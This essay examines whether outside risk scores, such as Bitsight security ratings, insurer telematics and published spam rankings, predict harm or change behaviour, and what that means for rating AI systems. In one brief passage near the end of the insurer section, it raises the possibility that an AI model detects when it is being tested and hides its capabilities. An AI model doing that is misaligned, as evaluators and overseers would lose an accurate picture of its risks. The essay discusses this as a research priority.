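# Do external, continuous risk ratings of deployed AI systems predict harm and change what developers do?

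## What an external risk rating is and what it means for one to work

An external continuous risk rating is a score of an organisation's or product's risk that an outside party updates repeatedly. A credit score is roughly this kind of rating, but the harm is an unpaid debt. Cybersecurity ratings, which score how well companies protect their computers, and car insurers' records of how their customers drive are more closely related to accidents and failures. Researchers have studied these two kinds the most. Some insurers, researchers and policy bodies now want similar ratings for artificial intelligence (AI).

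Bitsight, a firm that sells cybersecurity ratings, gives a company a new score every day from 250 to 900, with higher scores for better security. It does this without visiting the company or sending it a questionnaire. According to Bitsight's *Cyber Security Information*, a proprietary algorithm weighs externally observable data from more than 120 sources to produce the score. Rating firms both collect data and buy it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* (2017). The result is an outside-in security score, which rates an organisation's cybersecurity from what an outsider can observe over the internet without the organisation's cooperation.

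Telematics means recording how someone drives, usually to set an insurance price. Many car insurers offer a programme in which a phone app, a plug-in device or an electronic tag records speed, braking, phone use and time of day. Consumer Reports describes drivers enrolling in the hope of a cheaper policy.

In both cases, an outsider repeatedly takes measurements and reduces them to a score that has consequences. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that large corporations consult security scores to judge the companies they work with, and that insurers check them before selling cyber policies. The scores mattered enough that more than two dozen US companies, including JPMorgan Chase and Starbucks, joined together that year to seek the right to understand and challenge them. A driver's score can raise or lower their insurance premium.

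Car insurers' driving scores and companies' security ratings differ in consent, access and financial stake. Drivers sign up to be scored, but companies mostly do not, and an article on the legal news site JD Supra noted that rating firms typically gather their data without the company's knowledge. The insurer's device is inside the car and records nearly every trip, while a security rater can observe a company only from outside. The insurer also pays the claims if the driver crashes, so it loses money when its score is wrong. A security rater sells its scores to the banks, agencies and other organisations that consult them, and a breach at a well-rated company damages the rater's reputation at most.

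### What gets rated when the subject is AI

With AI, it is less obvious what the score would rate. It could be the model, which is the trained software that produces text, images or decisions, or the deployed system, which also includes the instructions, tools, data, filters and human checks that surround the model in use. It could also be the developer, who builds the model, or the deployer, who puts it to use in a product or business. The definitions in the EU's AI Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, differ slightly from these. If a firm builds a chatbot on another company's model and sells it under its own name, the firm is a deployer in the sense above, but the Act counts it as a "provider".

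The choice matters because the same model can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for insuring AI agents, which are systems that take a general instruction, form a plan and act on it with little or no human oversight. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is in that business.) The paper compares an agent that trades autonomously at a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Even if the model and its safeguards were identical, the likelihood and size of a loss would be very different. The paper also cites the Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. A rating of the underlying model might have missed that failure, since whether a chatbot checks its answers against the real policy depends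 largely on the system around the model.

A rating can also cover the right company but the wrong risk. In November 2026 Black Kite, another seller of outside-in security scores, published a scan of 18,160 AI suppliers. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026), a report in the cyber-insurance trade press, lists what the scan looked for: unpatched software, weak email authentication, and staff logins in records stolen by malware. These checks all concern the supplier's own computers, so a supplier could pass every one and still sell an agent that makes up refund policies.

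*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) finds that responsibility for managing agents' risks is also spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that none of them can ensure on its own that an agent is reliable. A company may therefore receive a poor score for a deployed system without being able to fix the cause.

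### Predicting harm and reducing it

A rating can "work" in two senses. It can predict harm, if parties with worse scores go on to cause or suffer more of it. It can also change behaviour, if parties take more care because they know someone is rating them, and harm falls as a result. Either can happen without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

To be useful, a risk rating should predict later harm better than easily obtained facts such as a company's size and industry. Large companies offer attackers more to attack, so a security score that only marked down large companies would probably "predict" breaches, but so would a list of revenues. Many insurers already rely on such facts. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that most cyber insurers price a policy on the customer's revenue and sector and take little account of the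 customer's actual security. A drop in a score after a breach becomes public doesn't count as prediction, because it only records the breach.

A rating reduces harm if the same parties would have done more harm without it. A rating can predict harm, reduce it, do both, or do neither.

A rating can both predict harm and change what developers do. Suppose a bank buys security scores for its suppliers, and those with low scores are the ones that would be breached if nothing changed. The bank refuses to renew their contracts until they repair the faults. They make the repairs, and breaches fall.

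A rating can predict well without changing what the rated company does. Hinton found that some insurers that use Black Kite's data require a minimum score before they will sell a policy, while others pass reports on to the companies they insure. If an insurer required a minimum score but told no one, the score might separate good applicants from bad ones very accurately, but a company that didn't know about its score would have no reason to act on it.

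A rating can change behaviour without predicting harm. Suppose an insurer's telematics device is so badly calibrated that its scores are close to random. Drivers who don't know this all slow down by about the same amount because the insurer is watching. Crashes fall among safe and risky drivers alike, but the scores are still useless for telling them apart.

A rating can also fail both to predict harm and to reduce it. A rater might score AI companies by counting the safety policies on their websites. Within a year, every company could publish the full set and earn top marks while its agents fail as often as before. This is gaming, which means raising a score without lowering the risk it is meant to measure. Gaming is a change in behaviour, so showing that a rating works requires showing that harm fell, not just that rated companies did something differently.

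The two aims can conflict. In the bank's case, the suppliers with the worst scores made repairs and then had no breach, so anyone who later compared scores with breaches would find the low scorers doing surprisingly well. A more effective warning would therefore look like a less accurate forecast. Computer scientists study this as performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how a prediction can change what it predicts, making itself wrong or making itself come true. A low rating could come true if it drove away customers and left the company with less money for security. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who predicts an illness in order to prevent it. Nobody would call that forecast a failure if the patient stayed well. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that someone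 whose predictions have consequences can become accurate either by learning how the world already behaves or by steering it towards what they predicted. A rater's accuracy record alone does not show which of these happened.

Harm can also fall without any rated company improving, if ratings predict harm well and buyers use them to switch from risky AI products to safer ones. That would be a real benefit, but it would not show that ratings change what developers do.

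### Safer from the start, or safer because of the rating

Judging a rating is hard mainly because the parties who accept one are rarely typical. NAIC's *Want Your Auto Insurer to Track Your Driving?* (2021), a consumer guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, says telematics can save money for people whose driving is already low-risk and can motivate people to drive better. Either effect would leave monitored drivers with fewer crashes than unmonitored ones, but monitoring prevents crashes only if it makes people drive better.

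A made-up example shows how to separate the two. Suppose 200 companies run AI agents that handle customers' orders. Half of them agree to an external continuous risk rating and half decline. The table gives the number of harmful incidents per million tasks in each group.

| | Year before the rating | Year after it began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated companies | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Unrated companies | 12 | 11 | −1 |
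| Gap between them | 4 | 6 | +2 |

In the second year the difference was 6 incidents (5 against 11), which the seller of the rating would naturally cite. A difference of 4 already existed before anyone had rated anything. This is the selection effect, the part of a difference in harm that exists because safer parties choose, or are chosen, to be rated. The other 2 incidents are the incentive effect, the part that exists because being rated changes behaviour.

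Selection can also make a helpful rating look harmful. If insurers demanded ratings only from companies with a bad record, the rated companies would start out worse than unrated ones.

How much selection matters depends on who is using the ratings. An insurer setting a price can accept it, because customers who volunteer for scrutiny are good customers whatever the reason. A government considering compulsory ratings has to separate selection from the incentive effect, because only the incentive effect remains once every company is rated.

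The calculation in the table, called difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. The unrated companies improved by 1 incident per million tasks, perhaps because models got better for everybody, so we subtract 1 from the rated companies' improvement of 3 to get an incentive effect of 2. This assumes that without the rating both groups would have improved by the same amount, which we cannot fully check with the data. The assumption would fail if, for example, a company hired a safety team in the same month it signed up for a rating. If we instead assume that both groups would have improved by the same proportion, the incentive effect is about 2.3.

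Choosing at random which companies get the rating avoids most of this. With enough companies, the rated and unrated groups then differ at the start only by chance, so the rating caused any later gap in harm that is larger than chance would produce.

Relative risk is the rate of harm in one group divided by the rate in a comparison group, so for the rated companies in the second year it is 5 divided by 11, or about 0.45. A relative risk doesn't show how common the harm is, so it needs to be read alongside the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs in the whole population over a stated period. If 1 in 100 well-scored companies has a breach in a year and 3 in 100 badly scored ones do, the relative risk is 3, but 97 of every 100 badly scored companies have no breach that year.

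Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or tasks done by an AI agent. To account for it, the table gives incidents per million tasks, not per company. Hinton reports that Black Kite found stolen staff logins far more often at large AI suppliers than at tiny ones. Its research chief accepted that bigger companies have more machines to infect, but Black Kite had not adjusted for this by calculating figures per employee. For AI, Trout and colleagues call company size and revenue crude measures of exposure, because a large firm can run one little-used summarising tool while a small one runs many customer-service agents.

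### Who hopes for AI ratings, and who doubts them

Insurers have the most direct interest in external risk ratings. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that insurers cannot see which AI models their customers run, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. This exposes them to adverse selection, where the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy, and to moral hazard, where customers take less care once they have cover. These are the reverse of the selection and incentive effects. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI risk. Trout and colleagues think the annual questionnaire is not enough by itself and would add repeated technical tests. They imagine a composite score for AI agents, modelled on the points scale US insurers use to grade towns'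 fire protection, and usage data supplied by model providers, much as a car supplies driving data.

Buyers also want information about the risks of AI systems. Bengio and colleagues describe uncertainty about agents' reliability and security as a barrier to their adoption. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that public bodies require outside audits of advanced AI when they buy it, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. Audits differ from continuous ratings, but both meet the need for an outsider's judgement.

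Schwarcz and Wolff expect little of this to make AI safer. They argue that public reports of AI harm cover a small and unrepresentative share of what happens, and that any loss data insurers collect will soon be out of date. Examining each customer's AI takes expertise that most insurers lack and money they would rather not spend while competing for a growing market. So insurers will base premiums on size and sector, as they did in cybersecurity, and spending on safety will not lower a developer's premium. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concedes that an insurer that cannot price a particular company's technology loses an important tool against moral hazard. But he argues that a government agency would struggle with the same uncertainty, and that even a crude premium makes AI companies face some of the cost of future disasters now. He may be right, but a rating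 is meant mainly to give a company a reason to choose the safer of two designs, and a premium that depends only on size does not do that.

Another doubt is that an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested and hide what it can do. Bengio and colleagues list evaluations that still work under these conditions among their research priorities. Drivers also know about the device in their car, but it runs on nearly every trip, whereas a test covers only a sample of what a model does.

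## Testing whether a score predicts harm: the record of security ratings

Rating firms, insurers and academics have been comparing security scores with later breaches and insurance claims for more than ten years. Most of these tests used scores or scan data from one company, Bitsight, so they are much weaker evidence of how well its competitors' ratings predict harm. Knowing how a rater turns internet data into a score helps in judging the tests.

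### How a rater builds a score

A rater first works out which IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, a company uses. No single public directory lists who uses each one. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) describes how Bitsight, where Jacobs then worked, did this in 2015. A researcher started from the company's main website, found its subsidiaries through news reports and financial filings, and searched registries and routing records for each one's addresses. A second researcher checked the work. By 2015, Bitsight had mapped 1.8 billion addresses, and its data for that year covered nearly 37,000 organisations.

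Small companies are the hardest to match to internet addresses. In *Scoring the Unscorables*, Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) explain that registries often list only the internet provider that holds a block of addresses, not the small business that uses it. Cloud companies such as Amazon also routinely rotate addresses, and a firm that runs everything in the cloud may have no addresses of its own to scan.

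The rater's computers then try to connect to the addresses on the list. Each address has thousands of numbered ports, and a given kind of service, such as email or remote login, usually uses the same one, so the ports that respond indicate which services a company has left open to the internet. In 2015, Bitsight scanned 250 ports about once a month. When a server offered encryption, the scanner tested which methods it accepted and saved its certificate, a digital document used to verify the server's identity.

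Raters also gather signs of trouble that a scan would miss. Many botnets (networks of hijacked computers) receive commands from web addresses that the malware generates by a formula. A security firm that works out the formula can register some of these addresses and record which companies' machines connect to them.

Raw counts of faults would make every large company look bad, so Edwards and colleagues used rates. They calculated the share of a company's encrypted services that had expired certificates, weak keys or similar faults. They also counted the files shared per employee over peer-to-peer networks, which many careful employers block. Finally, they sorted services by how safe it is to leave them open. Telnet, an old remote-login service that sends passwords unencrypted, counted as risky, while SSH, which encrypts them, counted as reasonable.

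Finally, the rater weights these components and combines them into the score. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,188 sets of results from one commercial platform, where many checks apply only to some companies. For example, a rater can't grade the settings of a mail-security feature that a company doesn't use. Companies with low scores tended to have fewer applicable checks, so the scores that damage a company most may be based on less evidence.

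All these steps leave room for judgement, and rating firms judge differently. *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023), by Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, compares how five vendors ranked the same companies by risk. The rankings were inconsistent, and in their overall scores the vendors often gave most weight to data with little or no value for predicting claims. Hanad and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, by Keskin and colleagues, that also found substantial disagreement. So evidence that one vendor's score predicts breaches doesn't show that another's does if the two rank the same companies differently.

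### Tests by Bitsight and its partners

The least independent evidence comes from the companies that sell the ratings. Bitsight compared the ratings of 27,458 companies over two years with 2,671 breach events. Companies rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have had a publicly disclosed breach as companies rated 700 or higher. SecurityScorecard, a competitor that grades companies from A to F, reports that those with an F are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those with an A.

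In each case, a company that sells ratings compared the two ends of its own scale. That gives little idea of how the score performs in the middle, where most companies are. SecurityScorecard's larger multiple doesn't show that its score is better. A rater that gave an F to only the few worst companies would get a larger multiple than one that gave an F to the worst tenth, even if both ranked the companies identically.

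Edwards and colleagues used Bitsight's data and found a link between botnet infections and each of the three kinds of visible fault they examined: badly configured encryption, risky services left open to the internet, and file sharing. But they averaged faults and infections over the same year, so the result shows that the two occur together, not which came first. An infection is also a weaker outcome than a breach, and Bitsight's commercial score already includes botnet infections. Edwards and colleagues don't claim that the faults cause the infections. They suggest that both result from a company's generally poor security.

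A better test uses outcomes that the rater doesn't control, as Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022) does. Bitsight gave Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, its scores and component grades. The broker matched these to its clients' insurance records, which it did not show to Bitsight. Bitsight published the result. Both companies stood to gain from a favorable result, because Bitsight sells the scores and cyber insurance is easier to arrange when insurers trust a measure of risk.

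The study covered about 12,000 organisations between 2018 and 2021. Many appear in more than one year, so the unit of analysis is the company-year, of which there were almost 16,000. An incident was a malicious attack that led the client to notify its insurer or make a claim, and the incident rate was 2.35%. The study compared scores from the start of each year with incidents during that year, so it tested the scores as forecasts.

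Companies rated 700 to 750 were 1.1 times as likely to have an incident as those rated 750 or more. The relative risk was 1.5 for companies rated 650 to 700, 3.2 for those rated 500 to 650, and 4.8 for those below 500. Risk hardly changes near the top of the scale and climbs steeply below 650. But Marsh McLennan doesn't describe adjusting for company size. There were only about 375 incidents (2.35% of 16,000), so the figure for the lowest band may be based on very few of them.

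Bitsight's overall rating was only the fifth-best predictor, behind four of its own components. The strongest was patching cadence, which reflects how many of a company's systems have important known flaws and how quickly the company fixes them. The other three were out-of-date software on computers, out-of-date software on phones and tablets, and unwanted programs on the company's devices. All four had small weights in the overall score. Bitsight planned to revise its formula partly on the basis of the study. That is sensible, but someone then has to test the new formula on later incidents, because weights chosen to fit the claims from 2018 to 2021 could fit those claims well without predicting new ones.

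### What a relative risk of 4.8 means for one company

A relative risk of 4.8 sounds like a verdict on the lowest-rated companies. To see what it means for any one of them, we need the base rate and the number of companies in each band. Marsh McLennan gives the first, and the second column below is an assumption. Let *r* be the yearly incident rate among companies rated 750 or more. In a population of 10,000 companies with a 2.35% base rate there are 235 incidents, so

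3,000*r* + 3,000(1.1*r*) + 2,000(1.5*r*) + 1,800(3.2*r*) + 200(4.8*r*) = 235

which gives *r* = 1.47%. The other rates follow from it, if no company has more than one incident in the year.

| Rating | Companies (assumed) | Relative risk | Companies with an incident | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 or more | 3,000 | 1.0 | 44 | 1.5% |
| 700–750 | 3,000 | 1.1 | 48 | 1.6% |
| 650–700 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 44 | 2.2% |
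| 500–650 | 1,800 | 3.2 | 85 | 4.7% |
| 300–500 | 200 | 4.8 | 14 | 7.0% |

Of the 200 lowest-rated companies, 186 (93%) get through the year without an incident. Other band sizes would change this figure only a little, because the top band's incident rate can't be higher than the average of 2.35%, so the bottom band's can't be higher than 4.8 times that, or about 11%.

Whether this is useful depends on the user. An insurer with thousands of policies can make money from the difference between 1.5% and 7%. A bank that dropped every supplier rated below 500 would lose 186 suppliers that were not going to have an incident that year and avoid 14 that were. It would also keep the suppliers that account for the other 221 incidents. Most incidents happen at companies with middling or good scores because there are so many more of them.

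### Insurance claims and company size

In a 2023 study, Gallagher Re compared scan data with facts insurers already had as predictors of claims. It combined policies from an 18-month period, the claims that followed, and 22 Bitsight risk factors as they stood when each policy began. It trained a statistical model on 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%. Revenue and industry predicted claims better than any scan factor. Most scan factors added nothing once the model had the others, because a company that does badly on one tends to do badly on several.

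Gallagher Re found that a company's record over 365 days predicted claims materially better than a snapshot from the day the policy began, most clearly for patching. This result favours continuous rating over a single inspection. A snapshot can catch a careful company in a bad week or a careless one just after a clean-up, while a year of observations shows which faults keep coming back.

The follow-up, Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024), was much larger, covering over 62,000 companies in 67 countries and more than 1,000 claims. Bitsight again supplied the data and had no access to the claims, but Gallagher Re has an interest of its own because it sells insurers tools for using scan data. When its model used scan data alone, the worst-ranked fifth of companies were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the best-ranked fifth. Adding revenue, industry, location and policy limit raised the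 figure to 6.93. For both figures, the model reweighted Bitsight's measurements to fit claims, and a company's ordinary Bitsight score doesn't include that reweighting.

In both studies, the model identified the worst fifth of companies but did not distinguish well among the rest. Companies with excellent outward-facing security made about as many claims as those with good security. Gallagher Re attributed this in 2023 to the fact that much ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, is automated and untargeted. Attackers scan the internet for easy openings, and a company without any is probably safe from most of them, however good the rest of its security is. For email fraud, however, the worst 60% of companies had a raised risk, perhaps because the fraud often depends on a person making a mistake, which a scan can't observe.

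Two of the strongest signals in 2024 had little to do with how well a company protected itself. The number of IP addresses a company had, which measures exposure because more addresses mean more machines to attack, was the second-best predictor after revenue. The other was whether Bitsight had mapped the company's addresses with some human checking or entirely by software. In every revenue band, companies with human-checked maps were more likely to make a claim. Gallagher Re doesn't explain why. Plausibly, Bitsight's staff spend their time on companies that others consider important, and those companies may also attract attackers. According to Edwards and colleagues, in 2015 Bitsight chose organisations to map because they were economically prominent or because industry partners had referred them.

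The rise from 3.17 to 6.93 shows that company facts add a lot to scan data. For a rating, it matters more how much the scan adds to the facts, which Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022) tested directly in *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*. The MIT team studied 38,345 healthcare, retail, and oil and gas companies, using scores from Bitsight and breach records from Bitsight and a public incident database. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen breached company a higher risk than a randomly chosen unbreached one, so random guessing would score 50%.

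A model that had only each company's sector and number of employees reached 76.5%. Adding Bitsight's scores raised this by only 1.3 percentage points, to 77.8%, so the scores contain some information that size and sector lack. Adding facts about each company's technology suppliers, including the suppliers' own scores, raised it to 78.7%. The scores did not noticeably improve detection among the companies that the models ranked as riskiest, where a user would most want improvement. This seems to conflict with Gallagher Re's finding that scans are best at spotting the worst companies, though Gallagher Re counted insurance claims in many industries and Hu and colleagues counted reported breaches in three.

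Hu and colleagues argue that small gains are valuable because a breach is so expensive. The scores may also add more to prediction than they appear to. US health-privacy rules require healthcare organisations to report breaches, and a breach at a large company is more likely to make the news. If small companies' breaches often go unrecorded, sector and size will seem to predict breaches better than they do, leaving less for the scores to explain.

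### Comparing a hospital with itself

No study can adjust for every difference between companies. Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, partly avoided this problem by comparing each hospital with itself. The ratings came from Bitsight, and the breach data came from a US health department register, to which hospitals must report breaches affecting more than 500 people. The sample was 257 hospitals that had a breach between 2014 and 2019 and 331 similar hospitals that did not.

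Choi and Johnson's model included hospital fixed effects, so the estimate depends only on whether breaches came in years when a hospital's rating was lower than usual for that hospital. Size, ownership, teaching status and anything else that stayed the same over the period can't affect it. To keep a breach from lowering the rating used to predict it, they lagged the ratings by a month and, for the year after a breach, substituted the rating from the month before the breach.

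Each extra point on the rating went with 0.6% lower odds of a breach. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) This compounds, so a rise of 100 points went with about 45% lower odds (0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). Of all the tests, this one gives the best reason to think that a security score reflects more than the type of organisation. But it can't rule out changes within a hospital that affected both its rating and its risk of a breach. For example, a merger could lower a hospital's rating and bring in the badly run computers that attackers later got into.

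The paper's absolute probabilities are much less reliable. Its results section gives the yearly chance of a breach as 49.4% for a hospital rated 300 (95% confidence interval 21.5% to 77.2%) and 38.3% for one rated 400 (2.5% to 74.1%). The abstract gives 14% to 33% for low-rated hospitals, and Choi and Johnson's abstract in the final journal issue still has those figures. Bitsight's account of the study, Burton's *Independent Study Finds Hospitals With Low Bitsight Ratings Have Greater Breach Risk*, quotes the higher figures from the results section.

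Neither range applies to hospitals in general, because Choi and Johnson selected hospitals that had been breached. Breaches occurred in 7% of the hospital-years in their sample, compared with under 1% a year among the roughly 4,800 hospitals they started from. This kind of sampling inflates the probabilities but doesn't distort the odds figure, because that figure compares good and bad years at the same hospital.

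### Scores that academics built themselves

Some researchers have built their own scores instead of using a rating firm's. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues used 258 externally visible features of organisations' networks to predict security incidents. Five features described misconfigured systems, one described size, and the rest tracked malicious activity coming from the network, such as spam. The model correctly identified 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that did not. Two of the researchers had a commercial interest, since they also worked for QuadMetrics, which offered its own risk ratings.

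The most recent test is Sarabi and colleagues (2025), whose three researchers all worked on the 2015 study. One of them, Karir, is now at SignetRisk Analytics. This time they did not use IP addresses, to avoid the problem with small companies. Instead, a program visited each organisation's website and recorded the technologies it could recognise, such as the content-management system, visitor trackers and protection against bots. It found 55 on the site of the genetic-testing company 23andMe. The program worked on more than 95% of the breached organisations' sites, whatever the organisation's size.

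The model reached an AUC of 89.2%, far above the 77.8% that Hu and colleagues got from company facts and Bitsight scores, but the two tests were not equally hard. Hu and colleagues had to tell breached companies from others in the same few industries. Sarabi and colleagues took their victims from two lists of publicly reported incidents and compared them with a random sample of popular websites that had a privacy policy. A model could do well partly by learning to recognise the websites of established organisations. In the main test, the program also visited the victims' sites after the incidents, so it may have recorded some technologies that the victims added in response.

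At one setting, the model that Sarabi and colleagues trained on a general incident database correctly flagged 78% of the victims and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If it performed equally well on 10,000 companies with Marsh McLennan's 2.35% incident rate, it would flag 183 of the 235 that had an incident, along with 977 that didn't. About 84% of its warnings would be false alarms because the base rate is so low.

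### Missing incidents and changing attacks

None of these studies could count every breach. Public databases contain only what companies disclose, and Gallagher Re notes that companies have strong reasons to disclose as little as they can. Insurance claims reveal some of the undisclosed breaches, but only at companies that bought insurance. Some companies also never discover that they were breached. If those companies have the worst security, they will appear in the data as badly rated companies that had no breach, and the score will look less accurate than it is.

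Insurers also change the data by using it. Seymour and Woods (2024), in *Effectiveness of Security Controls*, a presentation to US insurance regulators, point out that once an insurer finds that a fault predicts claims, it stops covering companies that have it or makes them fix it. The fault then predicts fewer claims in the next study. Seymour works for Coalition, a cyber insurer that scans its customers. Marsh McLennan reports that insurers who write more than half of the world's cyber premiums use Bitsight data, so its sample may have included too few of the companies for which the score would have predicted claims best.

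Attackers change their methods too. Gallagher Re's 2023 study found that data on botnet infections did not improve predictions of claims, but suggested that the same data might have been valuable in 2016 and 2017, when attackers used botnets more. Between Gallagher Re's two studies, warning signs linked to home working, such as weak mobile apps, became better predictors, while open ports on office networks became worse ones. Seymour and Woods wonder whether ransomware gangs will still target the same remote-access devices in three years.

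Even within the same period, different types of attack have different kinds of victims. When Sarabi and colleagues trained a model on the general incident database and tested it on ransomware victims, its AUC was 79.3%, compared with 86.7% for a model trained on ransomware. The AUC fell just as much when they tested the ransomware model on general incidents. For these reasons, a security score needs regular retesting, and a good result from 2021 is weak evidence of how well the score predicts incidents in 2026.

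According to Gallagher Re, a vendor can scan every address in the older numbering system, IPv4, in about 45 minutes. The newer system, IPv6, has so many addresses that a full scan would take more than 300,000 years. Raters will instead have to search lists of addresses they already know are in use, and they may miss forgotten machines that a full scan would find.

### Why raising the score might not prevent a breach

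A measure can predict breaches without causing them. Revenue predicts insurance claims, for example, but that isn't a reason for companies to sell less. Gallagher Re found that companies were more likely to claim if a scan could detect a particular email security gateway, which filters out dangerous messages. It suspects that a gateway visible from outside may be badly set up. A company that removed its gateway because of this result would probably be worse off.

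Patching is a harder case because fast patching has two links to lower risk. It closes holes that attackers use, which Seymour and Woods say investigations of individual claims confirm. It is also a sign of a well-run IT department, which will be doing many other things properly. A study that compares fast patchers with slow ones measures both effects together, but a badly run company that hired a contractor to patch quickly and changed nothing else would benefit only from the closed holes. Seymour and Woods conclude that correlation is enough for an insurer that only sets prices, but that one offering discounts for better security needs to know what causes what.

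Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to measure the causal effect of security measures in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They used a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021, which asked about 20 security measures and whether the firm had dealt with an attack in the past 12 months. In the raw data, firms with more security measures had more incidents. We would expect this if firms buy protection after an attack, or because they know they are attractive targets.

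To get round this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which affects how many measures a firm has but is otherwise unrelated to whether it gets attacked. They chose whether the firm had fully implemented a government security directive from June 2017, well before any of the incidents in the survey. With this correction, more measures meant fewer incidents. For the riskiest firms, which were large and relied on online sales and cloud services, adopting all six of the most basic measures cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

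The weak point is the assumption that the directive affected incidents only through the measures on the list. In the survey, firms that fully implemented the directive had on average 15.8 of the 20 measures, and the others had 14.7. Incidents occurred at 42% of the first group and 49% of the second. If the extra measures explain the whole difference, each one prevents an incident at about 6 of every 100 firms, which seems like a lot. Some of the 7-point gap may exist because a firm that works through more than 140 pages of government guidance is probably also careful in ways the list doesn't record.

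Still, it is the best evidence here that better security prevents incidents, rather than just being correlated with fewer of them. A better score would not necessarily prevent them, though. The six basic measures include a strong password policy, two-factor login, antivirus software and the encryption of files and email. A rater scanning from outside can see little of this, so a company could raise its score by fixing every fault the scan finds without having any of these measures.

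## Testing whether publishing a score changes organisations: the spam experiments

Between 2011 and 2017, Andrew Whinston of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether organisations improve their security when their scores become public. In each experiment, they scored organisations from outside and compared those whose scores they revealed with those whose scores they withheld.

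### Why spam

All three experiments measured outgoing spam, the junk email sent from an organisation's network. Most organisations that send spam don't know it, because criminals have hijacked their computers into a botnet. Spam is therefore a sign that an outsider has broken in and could use the same opening to steal data. The abstract of the project's US government grant, on the site Grantome, compares spam to a sneeze as a sign of disease.

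Spam also suits a test of publicity because it mostly harms people outside the organisation that sends it. Tang, Linden and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure*, cite research estimating that spam costs others about 100 times what the spammer gains. An organisation that doesn't bear this cost has little reason to stop the spam, although other mail systems may start blocking its legitimate email.

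Finally, outsiders can count spam. Blocklist operators run spam traps and record which IP addresses send spam to them. The main list in the experiments, the Composite Blocking List (CBL), also counts the messages. The researchers matched each address to an autonomous system, a group of addresses that one organisation controls, and added up each system's messages for the month.

The first public rankings appeared in May 2011 on SpamRankings.net, which listed the ten networks that sent the most spam in each country it covered. The site also published lists for single industries. UT Austin's *Ranking Seeks to Protect Internet Users from Data Theft* (2011) named Cedars-Sinai in the US and Konkuk University Hospital in Korea as top spammers in health care. RIPE Labs' *Internet reputation experiments for better security*, which set out the plan before the launch, explains that the lists were narrow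 because a bank probably cares how it compares with other banks in its own country, but is unlikely to care how it compares with an internet provider or a bank on another continent.

### SpamRankings.net

Tang and colleagues tested the site in a quasi-experiment, which compares a treated group with an untreated one but doesn't assign them by chance. They published rankings for the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey, chosen because the rankings needed attention and the team had publicity contacts in North America and Europe. They matched each country with another of similar population and spam volume, where they collected the same data but didn't publish it. The experiment ran until January 2012 and covered 1,718 networks. The table shows how far each country's average monthly spam fell after the rankings began.

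| Ranked country | Fall in spam | Unranked match | Fall in spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | Indonesia | 50% |
| Canada | 49% | Malaysia | 42% |
| Belgium | 56% | Netherlands | 71% |
| Turkey | 45% | Iran | 20% |

Spam fell in all eight countries, by an average of 55% in the ranked countries and 46% in the others. Some of the decline was unrelated to the rankings. In 2011 Microsoft and its partners shut down Rustock, the largest botnet on record, and global spam immediately dropped by a third.

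Tang and colleagues then compared individual networks, adjusting for how much spam each had sent before and how many IP addresses it had. After the adjustment, networks in ranked countries sent 17,757 fewer spam messages a month than networks in unranked countries. That is 15.9% of their average of 111,899 before the rankings, which the paper rounds to 16% for its headline figure.

The figure depends heavily on the adjustment. Without it, the gap was 103,197 messages, largely because networks in the ranked countries had been sending about half as much spam from the start. Tang and colleagues also repeated the analysis using the logarithm of spam volume, which keeps a few very large spammers from dominating the result. They got a coefficient of −2.82, which would mean a fall of 94% (1 − e^−2.82). That isn't believable. More likely, the adjustment failed to remove differences that existed before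 the rankings.

The estimated effect of the rankings may also include part of a fall in spam that came before them. The paper's country totals imply that US spam fell from about 154 million messages in March 2011 to 57 million in April, before the first ranking came out in May, and the analysis uses the average of those two months as its baseline. Belgium and the Netherlands are probably the most natural pair to compare, and RIPE Labs had used them as its example of how to test the idea. Spam fell further in the Netherlands, which had no rankings, than in Belgium.

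With only eight countries, a single network can also have a large effect on the result. In Indonesia, the worst network sent 83% of the country's spam in an average month. The estimated effect of the rankings also varied over time, peaking in the fifth month and shrinking by about two-thirds by the seventh.

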